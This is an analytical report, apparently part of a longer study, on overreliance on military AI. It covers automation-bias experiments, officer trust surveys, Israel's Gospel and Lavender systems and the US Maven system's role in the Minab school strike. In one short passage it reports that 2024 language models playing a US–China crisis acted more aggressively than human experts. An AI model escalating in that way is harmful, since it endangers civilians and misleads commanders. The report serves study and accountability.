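All four percentages are shares of all easy rounds with AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong. Each person had five easy rounds, and four of the nine equally likely conditions involved an AI adviser. The expected number of such rounds is therefore 236 × 5 × 4/9 ≈ 524 for the cadets and 702 × 5 × 4/9 = 1,560 for the public, close to the reported totals of 516 and 1,592. But the advice was wrong in only about half of these rounds, and counting only those roughly doubles the rates at which people followed wrong advice.

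| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Easy rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to the AI's wrong answer | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Rounds with wrong advice, if half | 258 | 796 |
| Switches as a share of these | about 8% | about 18% |
| Adjusted estimate for wrong-advice rounds | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The adjusted estimates come from a regression on the rounds in which the AI gave wrong advice, controlling for age, sex, practice scores, attitudes to AI and background in it. The regression covered only 870 rounds, presumably because some people had skipped a question. Cadets followed the wrong advice about one time in twelve, and the public between one time in six and one in five. The 95% confidence intervals, 4.4–12.1% for cadets and 15.0–21.3% for the public, do not overlap.

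The same arithmetic casts doubt on the figures for algorithm aversion. If the AI was right in about 258 of the cadets' rounds, the 229 rounds counted as aversion make up almost 90% of them. Kahn and colleagues write that they looked for cases in which the AI contradicted a participant's first answer, but the totals are too large to include only those cases. The count apparently includes every round in which a participant kept their first answer and the AI was right, even if the AI had agreed with them.

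Most of the "averse" cadets were therefore probably right from the start. In the practice rounds, cadets were right 77% of the time and the public 52%, hardly better than guessing. The cadets probably had fewer mistakes for the AI to correct, so the similar percentages may hide a difference in how often each group refused help it needed. The figures also cannot support the paper's claim that both groups rejected good advice more often than they accepted bad advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot distinguish distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer. Someone who never changed an answer would score zero for automation bias and the maximum for aversion.

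### Why the cadets did better

Cadets knew more about AI than the public. Fourteen per cent of them answered both quiz questions on AI correctly, compared with about 0.3 per cent (25 of about 9,000 people) in the original public survey. The cadets were more excited about AI and also more worried about its dangers. The public leaned towards agreeing that AI is, on balance, more accurate than humans, but more cadets disagreed than agreed.

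The regression only partly supports Kahn and colleagues' tentative suggestion that West Point's training explains the result. Being at West Point made a clear difference, but background in AI, attitudes to it and practice scores had no detectable effect. Something else about the cadets may matter, such as their military training, their motivation or the way West Point selects them. The cadets also answered three years after the public, and ChatGPT came out in between. As the researchers point out, recognising a wing shape takes no knowledge of technology, but people's willingness to trust something called an "AI algorithm" could easily have changed in that time.

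The cadets also changed more of their answers when the survey described the adviser as well tested (8.5%) than when it described the adviser as still in testing (4.6%), and they treated AI and human advisers almost alike. The comparison group responded to neither difference. (The paper's summary tables give overall switching rates about twice as high as those in its text, for both groups, without explaining why.) Kahn and colleagues interpret the cadets' behaviour as well-calibrated trust. Relying more on an adviser described as well tested is sensible when test reports are honest and apply to the conditions of use. In the experiment, however, the "extensively tested" adviser was right no more often than the other one.

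Three features of the design may make over-reliance look rarer than it is in the field. Participants had to give an answer before they saw the advice, while many real systems show the recommendation first. They took the survey without the fatigue or danger of combat. They also could not make an error of omission, because in the rounds without advice they had no chance to revise their answer. Igloo White's analysts made this kind of error when they assumed that roads were empty because the sensors detected nothing.

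### A curve from nine countries

The comparison group came from a larger study, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, in which Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave the aircraft task to about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: Australia, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. They expected a pattern like the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate what they know. They predicted that people with no background in AI would distrust it, people with a little would trust it too much, and people with a lot would know when to check.

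One study combined knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it into an index from 0 to 1. In its model, the chance that a person changed an answer after AI advice rose from 20% at the bottom of the index to 25%, then fell to 16% at the top.

This curve is weaker evidence of over-reliance than it looks, because it counts all switches alike, whether from a wrong answer to a right one or the reverse. The top end is also uncertain. The study's published coefficients put the peak at an index of about 0.42, but three-quarters of respondents scored below about 0.31. The 16% seems to be the prediction for a score of 1, which nobody reached. For the highest score in the data, the same coefficients give about 19%, almost the same as for people with no background in AI. The simple averages do rise and then fall, with a peak near the middle of the sample, but too few people had enough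 background in AI to show what experts do.

A smaller result in the study's appendix is better evidence that knowledge of AI helps people choose when to take advice. Horowitz and Kahn looked at people who had done badly in the practice rounds and counted only switches that turned a wrong answer into a right one or a right answer into a wrong one. About 50% of these switches were improvements among people with little background in AI, compared with nearly 70% among those with the most.

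Confidence in one's own ability also mattered. People who got every practice round wrong later changed more than 25% of their answers on AI advice, while those with a perfect practice score changed 18%. When both advisers were described as well tested, people followed the human more readily, but when both were described as still in testing, they preferred the AI. People who distrusted AI in general paid little attention to how well tested a particular system was, so a good test report may not persuade operators who already distrust AI.

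### Israeli and Australian experiments

The aircraft task is very different from approving an air strike. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Ryan Shandler, Yahli Shereshevsky and Michael Gross, came closer by using a replica of a real AI targeting aid. The project aimed to learn whether decision-makers would defer to AI because it seemed objective and efficient, according to the University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*. The 2,015 Israeli participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from AI, especially if many civilians might die, according to Shereshevsky's summary in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026). The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information, and the researchers found no sign of automation bias.

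Whether this reluctance was a mistake depends on how good the machine's advice was, which people's preferences don't show. An officer who demands more evidence from a machine before a strike that may kill many civilians could simply be careful. The extra information made people as willing to act on the machine's recommendation as on a human's, but that is an improvement only if the recommendation is good enough to act on. According to the abstract on Schneier on Security, explanations encouraged "more thoughtful evaluations", which is a better sign than a higher approval rate. Shereshevsky warns that this is a single study with clear limits.

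Australian officer cadets seem to have ignored machine advice in an experiment by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, reported in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* The 81 cadets played the gunner of a remote weapon protecting a patrol. Each watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger approached, perhaps with a rifle, or with just a camera or phone, and could click the mouse to shoot. In some clips the researchers added labels like those of object-recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong. The labels did not detectably improve or worsen the cadets' decisions.

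With 81 participants, the experiment could have missed a small effect. It also tested the machine where it could help least, because a person who can see a rifle on the screen gains little from a box marked "rifle". An operator who sees only a symbol on a radar display cannot check it against the object itself. The Patriot crews of 2003 had very little time to find out what their symbols stood for, and neither the Australian clips nor the easy rounds at West Point recreate that situation.

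### What senior officers say they trust

Few studies have surveyed people who may later decide how an army uses AI. For *AI, trust, and the war room* (2026), Lushenko surveyed officers in October 2023 at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, from which the services draw many of their generals and admirals. He asked them to imagine a large war in which the Army adopted a new AI-enabled technology. Each officer read nine versions with randomly varied details, such as the technology's precision, its autonomy and the number of civilians killed, and rated their trust in the technology on a five-point scale, which Lushenko converted to a scale from 0 to 1.

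| Change in the description | Average change in trust |
|---|---|
| Most civilian deaths instead of fewest | −0.31 |
| Maximum precision instead of moderate | +0.11 |
| International regulation instead of none | +0.09 |
| Full autonomy instead of shared control | −0.09 |
| High contribution to the mission instead of medium | +0.05 |

Officers also trusted AI less for strikes than for gathering intelligence. Their trust did not clearly depend on whether the technology worked on the ground, in the air or in space, or on whether China and Russia had it too. The last result is surprising, since people often argue for adopting AI quickly to avoid falling behind a rival. One officer wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is." Lushenko (2024), in *Trust but verify*, had already reported that service members questioned the merits of working in teams with machines.

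These answers are reassuring about officers' attitudes but are weaker evidence about their decisions. An officer who distrusts AI in a survey may still rely on it under a heavy workload. Before rating their trust, the officers learned how many civilians had died, information that a commander deciding whether to use a system does not have. Their strongest reaction was therefore to an outcome rather than to evidence of reliability. Lushenko presents the survey as a study of strategic decision-making, but its scenario describes a technology that Army forces use in a war, not advice to a leader about whether to fight. He argues, plausibly, that officers apply similar standards at every level, but acknowledges that other researchers may want to test this with explicitly strategic scenarios.

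### The trouble with reliable machines

In both the West Point and nine-country experiments, the adviser was wrong about half the time. A fielded system with that record would not stay in use for long. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Operators of an accurate system have less reason to stay alert than the West Point participants who noticed some of the bad advice, so the 8.3% may be too low for those operators.

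This does not make an accurate system worse overall. Suppose one machine is wrong in 100 cases out of 1,000 and its alert operator catches half of the errors, so 50 get through. Another is wrong in only 10 cases, but its operator has stopped paying attention and catches one, so 9 get through. The second team is much safer. But a leader may still expect its operator to catch half of the errors, leaving only 5. He would then underestimate the remaining errors by almost half and might take risks he would otherwise refuse.

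### Language models as advisers

None of these experiments tested how people respond to a language model, which can argue fluently for its recommendation and answer objections. Most military research on language models has examined the models themselves. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) describes a 2024 comparison in which models playing a US–China crisis were significantly more aggressive than national-security experts and adapted poorly to different kinds of opponent. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites earlier work in which rewording or rerunning the prompt changed a model's decision.

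The 2024 models are long out of date, so their aggressiveness is poor evidence about current ones. Researchers should keep testing each new model for instability, because an officer who receives one confident recommendation cannot tell whether the model would give the same answer a minute later. Running the same question ten times takes little effort and would reveal such instability, although ten matching answers could still all be wrong.

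The Army War College's planning games show more directly how people respond to machine advice, since one team built on a flawed AI plan for half an hour. But the games had no comparison group working without AI or with a human adviser. A proper experiment would give staff teams a plan with a hidden fault, telling half of them that a colleague wrote it and the other half that an AI did. If the second group found the fault less often, that would show automation bias.

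### Remedies

The best-supported design remedy is to make people check the advice for themselves. A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that the most effective designs encourage users to engage critically with a recommendation and verify it independently. Explanations that are simplistic or take too much effort to follow may increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. The extra information in the Israeli study removed people's reluctance to accept the machine's advice, so researchers should next attach equally good explanations to right and wrong recommendations and test whether people can still tell them apart.

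Asking for a person's own judgement before showing the machine's is a simple way to encourage independent checking. All participants in the West Point experiment worked this way, so the experiment did not measure how much it helped. The safeguard also takes time, and a commander cannot put it into practice without enough people. If each independent judgement takes five minutes, 1,000 targets a day require 83 hours of work, or more than ten people on eight-hour shifts.

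The evidence for training is weaker than its advocates suggest, because none of these studies assigned training at random. Comparing cadets with the public can't separate the effects of training from other differences between the groups. West Point could learn more by giving half of a class extra practice with faulty advice and testing everyone a few months later. The Patriot record suggests that this practice should focus on hard cases.

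Machine advice affects teams as well as individuals. In an article for the Modern War Institute, Army research psychologist Michael Hay describes NASA flight-deck experiments in which crews with automated checklists followed wrong cues more often than crews with paper ones, and talked less before they decided. A second person is a weak safeguard if the crew stops discussing the problem once the machine has given an answer. Hay also thinks that career concerns give commanders a reason to defer to AI. An officer who follows the AI and is wrong can say that he used the best tool available, while one who overrules it and is wrong may look reckless. Better displays and more training would not remove that incentive.

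Hay wants the Army to run experiments at its combat training centres, where researchers could compare rested units with exhausted ones and vary how the AI presents its advice. He acknowledges that nobody yet knows how much automation bias will affect units under the stress of combat.

### The leaders missing from the experiments

Participants in these studies only accept or reject advice. Someone else has already chosen the system, the time limit and the number of people who check its output. In most of the historical cases, the serious misjudgment came at that earlier stage. McNamara set a deadline for Igloo White before anyone had tested the sensors in combat, and the Israeli army reduced the border guard over several years. Operators could not have reversed either decision, even if they had known exactly when to trust the system.

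Kahn and colleagues say that senior officers are at fault if they write standing procedures that tell soldiers to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. They suggest testing this with teams in a laboratory. Kahn has argued elsewhere that armed forces are unusually well placed to manage over-reliance because they control their users' testing, doctrine and training.

Software can also narrow a decision before anyone is asked to approve it. *The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) describes a targeting screen where an AI highlights one building while the aircraft overhead run short of fuel. The commander can accept or reject that building, but may never consider the others. A study that records only acceptance and rejection would miss the options the commander never considered.

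The number of recommendations may matter more than how well people judge each one. Shereshevsky gives the example of a human-led process that finds 100 targets a year and an AI system that produces 50 a day, or about 18,000 a year. Suppose a tenth of the targets are wrong in both cases and officers approve 8.3% of the wrong ones, the same rate as the cadets. They would approve about one wrong target a year under the human-led process and about 150 with the AI. The difference comes entirely from the number of targets, which the officers did not choose.

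Researchers could give war-college students a system's excellent test results, mention that real threats will be far rarer in the field than in the test, and ask how many analysts each student would keep to check the alarms. The answers would show whether future commanders allow for this lower base rate.

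## AI-assisted targeting in Gaza and Iran

Israel in Gaza and the United States in Iran have used AI to propose targets faster than any earlier staff could. Neither country has opened its records, and most of what outsiders know comes from unnamed officers and officials, whose accounts focus on what went wrong.

### Gospel and Lavender

The Israeli system called Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, recommends buildings and other structures for attack. Aviv Kochavi, who commanded the Israeli army until January 2023, said such a system produced 100 targets a day during the fighting of May 2021, whereas people used to find about 50 a year in Gaza. In November 2023 the army said it wanted the machine's recommendations to completely match an analyst's own identifications. Gospel could meet that standard and still be wrong wherever the analysts' intelligence was wrong.

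Lavender is software that lists suspected members of armed groups. Yuval Abraham (2024) described it in *'Lavender'*, an article for the magazine +972 based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. According to them, the software learned the characteristics of known militants, such as sharing a chat group with another militant or changing phones often. It gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to an armed group. At its peak the list held about 37,000 names.

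About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names and judged about 90% of them correct. After that, the officers told Abraham, the army let them act on a name without examining the data behind it. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure it was a man, because the armed groups had no female members. At that speed, one officer could approve all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or about five 40-hour weeks.

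The 90% figure is useful to an officer because, unlike a detection rate, it measures how often a name on the list is correct. A sample of 400 would be enough to estimate it to within about three percentage points. The standard of correctness is more doubtful, because the staff presumably checked each name against the army's own files, and a person wrongly listed there would have counted as a correct identification. One officer also complained that the training data had included civil defence workers.

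The 90% figure also depends on the cut-off score. If 10% of the 37,000 names were wrong, the list contained 3,700 people who were not militants, or about one in 590 of Gaza's other inhabitants. If commanders lowered the cut-off to get more names, and the software then wrongly listed one in 295 of those inhabitants without finding any more militants, the share of wrong names would rise from 10% to 18%. An officer who still quoted 90% would be overrating the list, even though the software had not changed.

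### The army's denial

The Israeli army rejected this account. It said that it used no AI system to identify militants or predict who was one, and called its information systems "merely tools for analysts". It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people whom officers could attack, and said that analysts had to check independently that each target was lawful.

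The dispute is partly about wording, since a database that cross-references sources can also rank people. The Guardian reported on a 2023 lecture in which the head of an AI centre in Unit 8200 described ranking people by their links to known militants and then setting a threshold. That is hard to reconcile with the army's denial that it tried to predict who was a militant. The lecture does not show how carefully officers checked names during the war. On that point, the public has only the accounts of six anonymous officers and the army's description of its own rules, which could both be true if commanders let the rules lapse.

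In experiments, Israeli military personnel were more willing to act on human intelligence than on AI. This also doesn't refute what the six officers told Abraham. The officers said their superiors pressed them for more targets, and the participants in the experiments were under no such pressure.

### The errors that commanders accepted

Later reporting put more of the blame on the risk to civilians that commanders were willing to accept. *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters* (Patrick Kingsley and colleagues, New York Times, 2024) describes an order that the military leadership issued at 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023. The order let mid-ranking officers attack thousands of militants and sites that had not been priorities in earlier wars, and risk killing up to 20 civilians in each strike. The army acknowledged that its rules had changed after the Hamas attack but said it had continued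 to follow the law.

Abraham's sources gave a similar limit of 15 to 20 civilians for a junior militant, and said the army accepted more than 100 for some senior commanders. A limit of 20 would permit up to 2,000 civilian deaths in 100 strikes on people from Lavender's list. About ten of those strikes would target the wrong person. A flawless list would have prevented those ten, but the limit would still have permitted up to 1,800 civilian deaths in the other 90. These figures are maximums rather than averages, but they show that little of the permitted harm depended on Lavender's accuracy.

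The commanders in these accounts had a measured error rate of about 10% and went ahead, so they were not obviously wrong about what the system could do. "Mistakes were treated statistically," one officer told Abraham. An objection to that is an objection to a decision about acceptable deaths, and a more accurate machine would not settle the disagreement.

The army may have overrated a cruder tool, a statistical model for estimating how many civilians were in a building. Kingsley and colleagues found that officers often used this model, which was based partly on phone use in the surrounding neighbourhood. A neighbourhood average is a poor guide to how many people are in one building, where several displaced families may be sheltering. If the estimate was too low, officers could exceed the limit of 20 without knowing it.

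### From a database entry to a strike in Iran

The United States used the Maven Smart System on a larger scale in the war that began on 28 February 2026. According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), senior officials said the system helped identify the most important targets and choose weapons for them.

A fixed target such as a naval base starts as an entry in a database. The Defense Intelligence Agency oversees the authoritative database, known as MIDB. MIDB dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on people typing in changes, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarizes a Los Angeles Times investigation. Intelligence officers are supposed to update and verify old entries with imagery or data from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, according to *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary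 Inquiry Says*, a New York Times report carried by the Oman Observer.

Maven combines this information with data from more than 150 sources. Staff can then plan a strike by clicking and dragging items within one program, which cuts hours or days of work to minutes, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. A commander decides whether to attack. US doctrine lets commanders request target vetting, a check of the underlying intelligence, but doesn't require it.

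Maven saves time mostly in planning. If a building is listed as a naval facility, a planner can match a missile to it in minutes, but somebody still has to check whether it is one, and that may take as long as it did before Maven. A staff that speeds up only the planning can plan strikes on more of the old entries in its files without checking any more of them.

Accounts differ on what the language model in Maven did. The Decoder reports that Claude, a model made by the American company Anthropic, was embedded in Maven and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times' sources said that Claude worked with Maven but did not directly create targets. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* also concluded that a chatbot had apparently not played a decisive part in choosing the school in Minab that American missiles hit that day. The accounts may describe the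 same work in different terms, since a model that sorts existing database entries by importance is in one sense suggesting targets without discovering any. None of them shows that Claude picked the school or describes what it would have had to read to notice the mistake.

### What the tempo shows

US forces struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and made about 13,000 strikes in 38 days, an average of 342 a day. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that they had hit 5,500 targets by 11 March and quotes the claim that AI tools can turn processes that once took hours or days "into seconds".

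The first day's rate of one target every 86 seconds is not a review time, because many people may have shared the work and started before the war. The average is

review time per target = total hours that reviewers spend / number of targets.

Suppose 50 people review 1,000 targets. Each target gets 24 minutes if they do all the work in one eight-hour shift on the first day, but five hours if each of them spent 100 hours on the list before the war. The rate of fire is the same in both cases. The 13,000 figure is a further problem because it counts strikes, and a single target, such as a large base, may take several.

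The fastest days of a campaign may not be the most dangerous. Planners can prepare the first day's target list in peacetime, but many of the targets found later are new. Kingsley and colleagues reported that Israel used up much of its list of vetted targets in Gaza within days. A slower day late in the war might therefore leave less time to check each target than the first morning did. To find out, outsiders would need to know when somebody last checked each target, and the Pentagon has not published those dates.

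### How accurate is Maven?

The best-known accuracy figures for Maven come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. In that data, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, and human analysts 84%. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30%. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) still quoted these figures a month into the Iran war, which suggests that nothing newer was public.

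These figures are little evidence of how Maven performed in 2026, because image recognition has improved a great deal since 2024 and the version used in the Iran war also had a language model. The figures also didn't measure wrong strikes. Identifying an object in a picture is an early step, and people may reject the result, so the figures don't imply that 40% of the targets in Iran were mistakes.

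They also measure a different task from the one that mattered most at Minab. Camouflaged lorries are difficult to recognise, and a Ukrainian drone developer told Livingstone that this was why automatic targeting still caught less than half of his company's targets. The school was in plain view, and the missing information was what people used the building for. A perfect score at spotting vehicles would have given an officer no reason to trust Maven on that question, and nobody has published a test of how often Maven detects that an intelligence file is out of date.

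### The strike on the Minab school

American and Israeli air strikes began at 9:45 a.m. local time on 28 February. An hour later, according to the provincial governor, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Amnesty International's *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) gives both times. Early reported death tolls ranged from 165 to 182. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that independent investigators later counted 157 dead, 123 of them children.

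American military intelligence had for years wrongly listed the school's site as belonging to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, Iran's parallel armed force, which had a naval compound next door. Satellite images had shown for almost ten years that new walls and entrances separated the school from the compound. These details come from a September 2026 Bloomberg investigation based on Pentagon officials with direct knowledge of the internal inquiry. Kalinin (2026) summarises the investigation in *Провал разведки и технологий* ("A failure of intelligence and technology") for the Ukrainian outlet Focus.

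In 2019 an American intelligence analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital tool. The tool was not linked to the database that planners used to develop targets, so the database still listed the site as a military facility. According to The Decoder, staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody corrected the entry. The planners' imagery was reportedly seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. The changes were already visible by then, so somebody looking for a school might have spotted it even in the old images.

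The repeated reviews suggest that speed alone does not explain the error. Staff had seven years after the analyst's note to correct the entry. More time on the morning of 28 February would have helped only if someone had used it to check a source other than the database.

Planners may also have had newer but misleading information. According to AsiaOne's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026), the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran reported that the United States had relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, and had not adequately verified it. Bloomberg's account, as Kalinin summarises it, is about the site's old classification instead. Both accounts could be true, because anyone who believed the site was a "naval facility" would find a report of a commander there credible, and that report might make the old entry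 look freshly confirmed.

### What the staff expected of Maven

EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites Bloomberg's reporting that Maven recommended the school site as a target. People involved in the inquiry told Bloomberg that some staff at US Central Command, which ran the war, had expected Maven to detect outdated or contradictory intelligence by itself.

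This is a clear example of a false capability belief, because the software apparently did not do the task named. Displaying data from 150 sources on one map does not test whether the records agree, but the mistake is easy to make because the program looks as though it has compared them. The 2019 note may not have been among the records at all. A person who had to open five separate databases would at least have known which ones they had not opened.

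The evidence that staff expected Maven to catch stale data is thin. The claim covers only "some" staff, and the officials who made it had a reason to share the blame with a contractor. Nobody has said whether those staff approved the strike. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the source data or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence that its software had caused the strike. It has an obvious interest in saying so. Still, if the site was already on a target list because of the old entry, a planner without Maven could have chosen it too.

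David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. He is probably right, but this kind of approval is no real check, as with the Patriot crews. An officer who sees a naval facility on the map, a recommendation to attack it and perhaps a report of a commander inside has no reason to refuse.

### The missing specialists

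Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth drastically cut back a Pentagon office that Congress had created to prevent accidental attacks on civilians (Michigan Public, 2026). According to Bloomberg's sources, the department's teams for this work shrank by about 90%. Central Command's team went from ten people to one, and nobody from it checked the Minab site before the strike.

A full team might not have saved the school. Ten people could not have examined every target closely, and they might have used the same database. But looking for schools near military sites was their job, and they would have had reason to consult public maps and recent images. Targeting staff mainly have to find the enemy, so a specialist who checks the same information for civilians is most useful when the database shows no problem with a target.

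The cuts also, in effect, delegated work to Maven. If the staff believed that Maven would detect contradictions, they had less reason to miss the specialists. The published accounts do not show that Hegseth cut the teams because of Maven, and he may well have had other reasons. Either way, planners had fewer people to ask and a program that seemed to have already checked for contradictions.

### The case that people were to blame

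Semafor's sources argue that human intelligence work failed and that AI might have prevented the strike. Public information showed a school at the site. Software can also compare satellite images of the same place pixel by pixel and mark what has changed. Without such a comparison, Semafor notes, reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt that the area was a military target. It is unclear whether anyone asked for one.

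Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who led Project Maven and then the Pentagon's first joint AI centre, also criticises the people involved. He sees no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence. He called targeting a moribund career field that had withered during two decades of counterterrorism, and said he could barely find people for it in 2017. Shanahan helped create Maven, so he may prefer to blame the staff around it, but software that came later can hardly have caused a shortage he noticed in 2017.

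The American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, which killed three people, also supports this side. George Tenet, then the director of the CIA, told Congress that the planners had picked the wrong building and that none of the databases they used to check it showed the embassy at its correct address. No AI was involved, so an institution can make this kind of mistake without it. In Iran's case, a neglected database entry was more likely because the Defense Intelligence Agency had paid less attention to the country's navy than to its missiles.

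So the human failure came first and was probably sufficient, but that does not excuse how the command used Maven. Semafor reported that the tools could have caught the error if somebody had requested a check, while Bloomberg reported that some staff thought no request was needed. Together, the accounts describe people who believed the system did automatically what it could do, at best, on request. The software's real abilities may have made that false belief more plausible.

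Neither account establishes whether anyone carried out target vetting, which is optional. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but reporters could not find out whether it had started vetting them. A former senior intelligence official said it would be unthinkable to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign. If Central Command did skip it, the remedy is simple. It would be more worrying if a school was approved as a target despite this formal check.

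### Three inquiries

The Pentagon's preliminary assessment found within two weeks that the United States was at fault. Investigators did not yet understand how the old data had reached Central Command, according to the New York Times report that also appeared as The Nightly's *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran*. They were also examining whether AI or other software was to blame. The department then opened a formal investigation.

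The inquiry's findings reached Central Command in April. An official told Egypt Independent that the later delay came from the need to examine failures that went back years and involved many layers. That is a reasonable explanation for a delay of a few weeks but a poor one for half a year. On 19 May Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said only that the inquiry "correlated" the strike with an American missile. At the start of July, after more than 120 days, there was still no official account (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, 2026). Later that month, members of Congress demanded that the Pentagon release the findings (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026).

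In October Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff not to expect the report's publication before the midterm elections of 3 November. Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) covered this, and Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) added that the report had been nearly finished for months. Both outlets are hostile to the administration, but the dates fit what the official had said about April. The report was still unpublished on 23 October.

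The UN mission's report, dated 14 September, found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. According to passages quoted by Anzalone (2026) in *UN Report*, the mission concluded that the missiles hit the building they were aimed at, which rules out a stray shot at the compound next door. In its view, the planners acted "wilfully" in the sense of recklessness, because they knew of a substantial risk that the building was civilian and attacked anyway. It did not conclude that they knew children were inside, although some coverage said it had accused the United States of intentionally targeting a school.

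This is in some tension with the leaks. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg describe people who were too sure of their intelligence, and someone who is sure sees no substantial risk. Whether the risk was known depends on whose knowledge counts. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office had pointed out long-standing deficiencies in the target database, so the institution knew that entries could be badly out of date, even if the officer who read this one did not. In the Patriot shootdowns, too, the institution had information that the operators lacked.

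The mission had no access to American records, and the US government did not answer its three letters. Its finding about what the planners knew is therefore weaker than its finding that the building was clearly a school with no sign of military use, which rests on evidence that outsiders can check. The Pentagon's investigators could question the planners, but their superiors decide what anyone else may read.

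### Using AI to check the targets

By September, without waiting for publication, Central Command had tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. The corrections reportedly include changes to Maven and more recent reviews of targets. The Pentagon has also announced an initiative on AI agents, programs that carry out several steps of a task by themselves. Some targeting experts want target data checked automatically against public services such as Google Maps, with a person reviewing any conflict.

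Such a check could work well. Suppose 100 of 10,000 targets have dangerously outdated entries, and an AI checker catches 90% of these but wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones. These rates are invented, but they illustrate what the command would need.

| Per 10,000 targets | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated entries that go unnoticed | 100 | 10 |
| Outdated entries flagged | 0 | 90 |
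| Sound entries flagged | 0 | 495 |
| Flags for a person to examine | 0 | 585 |

The checker would remove nine-tenths of the danger, but it would also produce 585 flags, of which about 15% would be right. If each took half an hour to examine, ten specialists could clear them in about four working days. The one specialist left at Central Command would need more than seven weeks. In a war, it would be easier to dismiss the flags or raise the threshold to produce fewer, so the value of the AI check depends partly on reversing the staff cuts.

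The check must also draw on something other than the file it is checking. A program that compares the old entry with reports copied from it will find that they agree. At Minab, public maps and new satellite images would be independent sources. But maps can be wrong, and an enemy who learns that a label can stop an attack may start labelling barracks as schools. This is a reason to send disagreements between sources to a person rather than let the software settle them either way.

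Even a perfect checker would leave the error in the authoritative database unless someone corrected the record. Somebody caught the Minab error in 2019, but the warning went into a separate tool and the database entry stayed unchanged. An AI system would repeat that failure faster if it flagged a school on a Central Command screen and nobody corrected the central record. The flag would protect the school from that plan, but planners preparing the next one, or at another command without the same checker, would still see the site listed as a naval facility.

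The AI check is therefore worth having as a last barrier, but it deals with each error only where it appears and leaves the central record uncorrected. Repairing the fault would not require advanced AI. Each confirmed correction would have to be entered in the record with its date and the name of the person who made it, and every system that uses the record would have to block a target while a conflict about it is unresolved. More recent reviews would help with this only if the reviewers could change the entry.

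MARS, a largely automated Pentagon database, is supposed to replace MIDB but is years behind schedule. At least two intelligence databases still have no connection to the authoritative one. When Bloomberg asked the Defense Intelligence Agency about the flaws and the delay, a spokesperson addressed neither directly and described its analysts' work as thorough.

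## Explanations of the overestimates and of their correction, compared across cases

Some staff at US Central Command reportedly expected Maven to notice outdated intelligence by itself. Sixty years earlier McNamara had expected too much of his sensors, and in between the Israeli army expected too much of its border barrier. Researchers have several explanations for mistakes like these, but they developed most of them to explain accidents. An accident doesn't always involve an overestimate, because a system can fail even when a leader knows exactly how reliable it is.

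### The cases side by side

The table lists the main cases. The time to correct runs from the first clear evidence against the belief to an official change, where both dates are known. The table omits Lavender because the commanders who used it seem to have known its measured error rate.

| Case | Who held the belief | What they delegated | Evidence against it | Who supplied it | Time to correct | Did it last? |
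|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE, 1960–62 | NORAD; both governments in public | Tracking aircraft | Nearly half of low-flying bombers escaped detection | NORAD's own exercises | Results mostly secret for 36 years | SAGE stayed in service |
| Igloo White, 1967–72 | McNamara, then parts of the Air Force | Finding trucks, later also aiming in some zones | Sensors below specification; doubtful truck counts; a missed build-up | Air Force analysts, Senate staff, North Vietnam's invasion | Over 4 years | The programme ended, the hope behind it did not |
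| NORAD alarms, 1979–80 | Authors of the alert rules | Orders to start bomber engines | Sensors showed no launches | Officers with direct sensor data | Minutes per alarm, months for repairs | Apparently |
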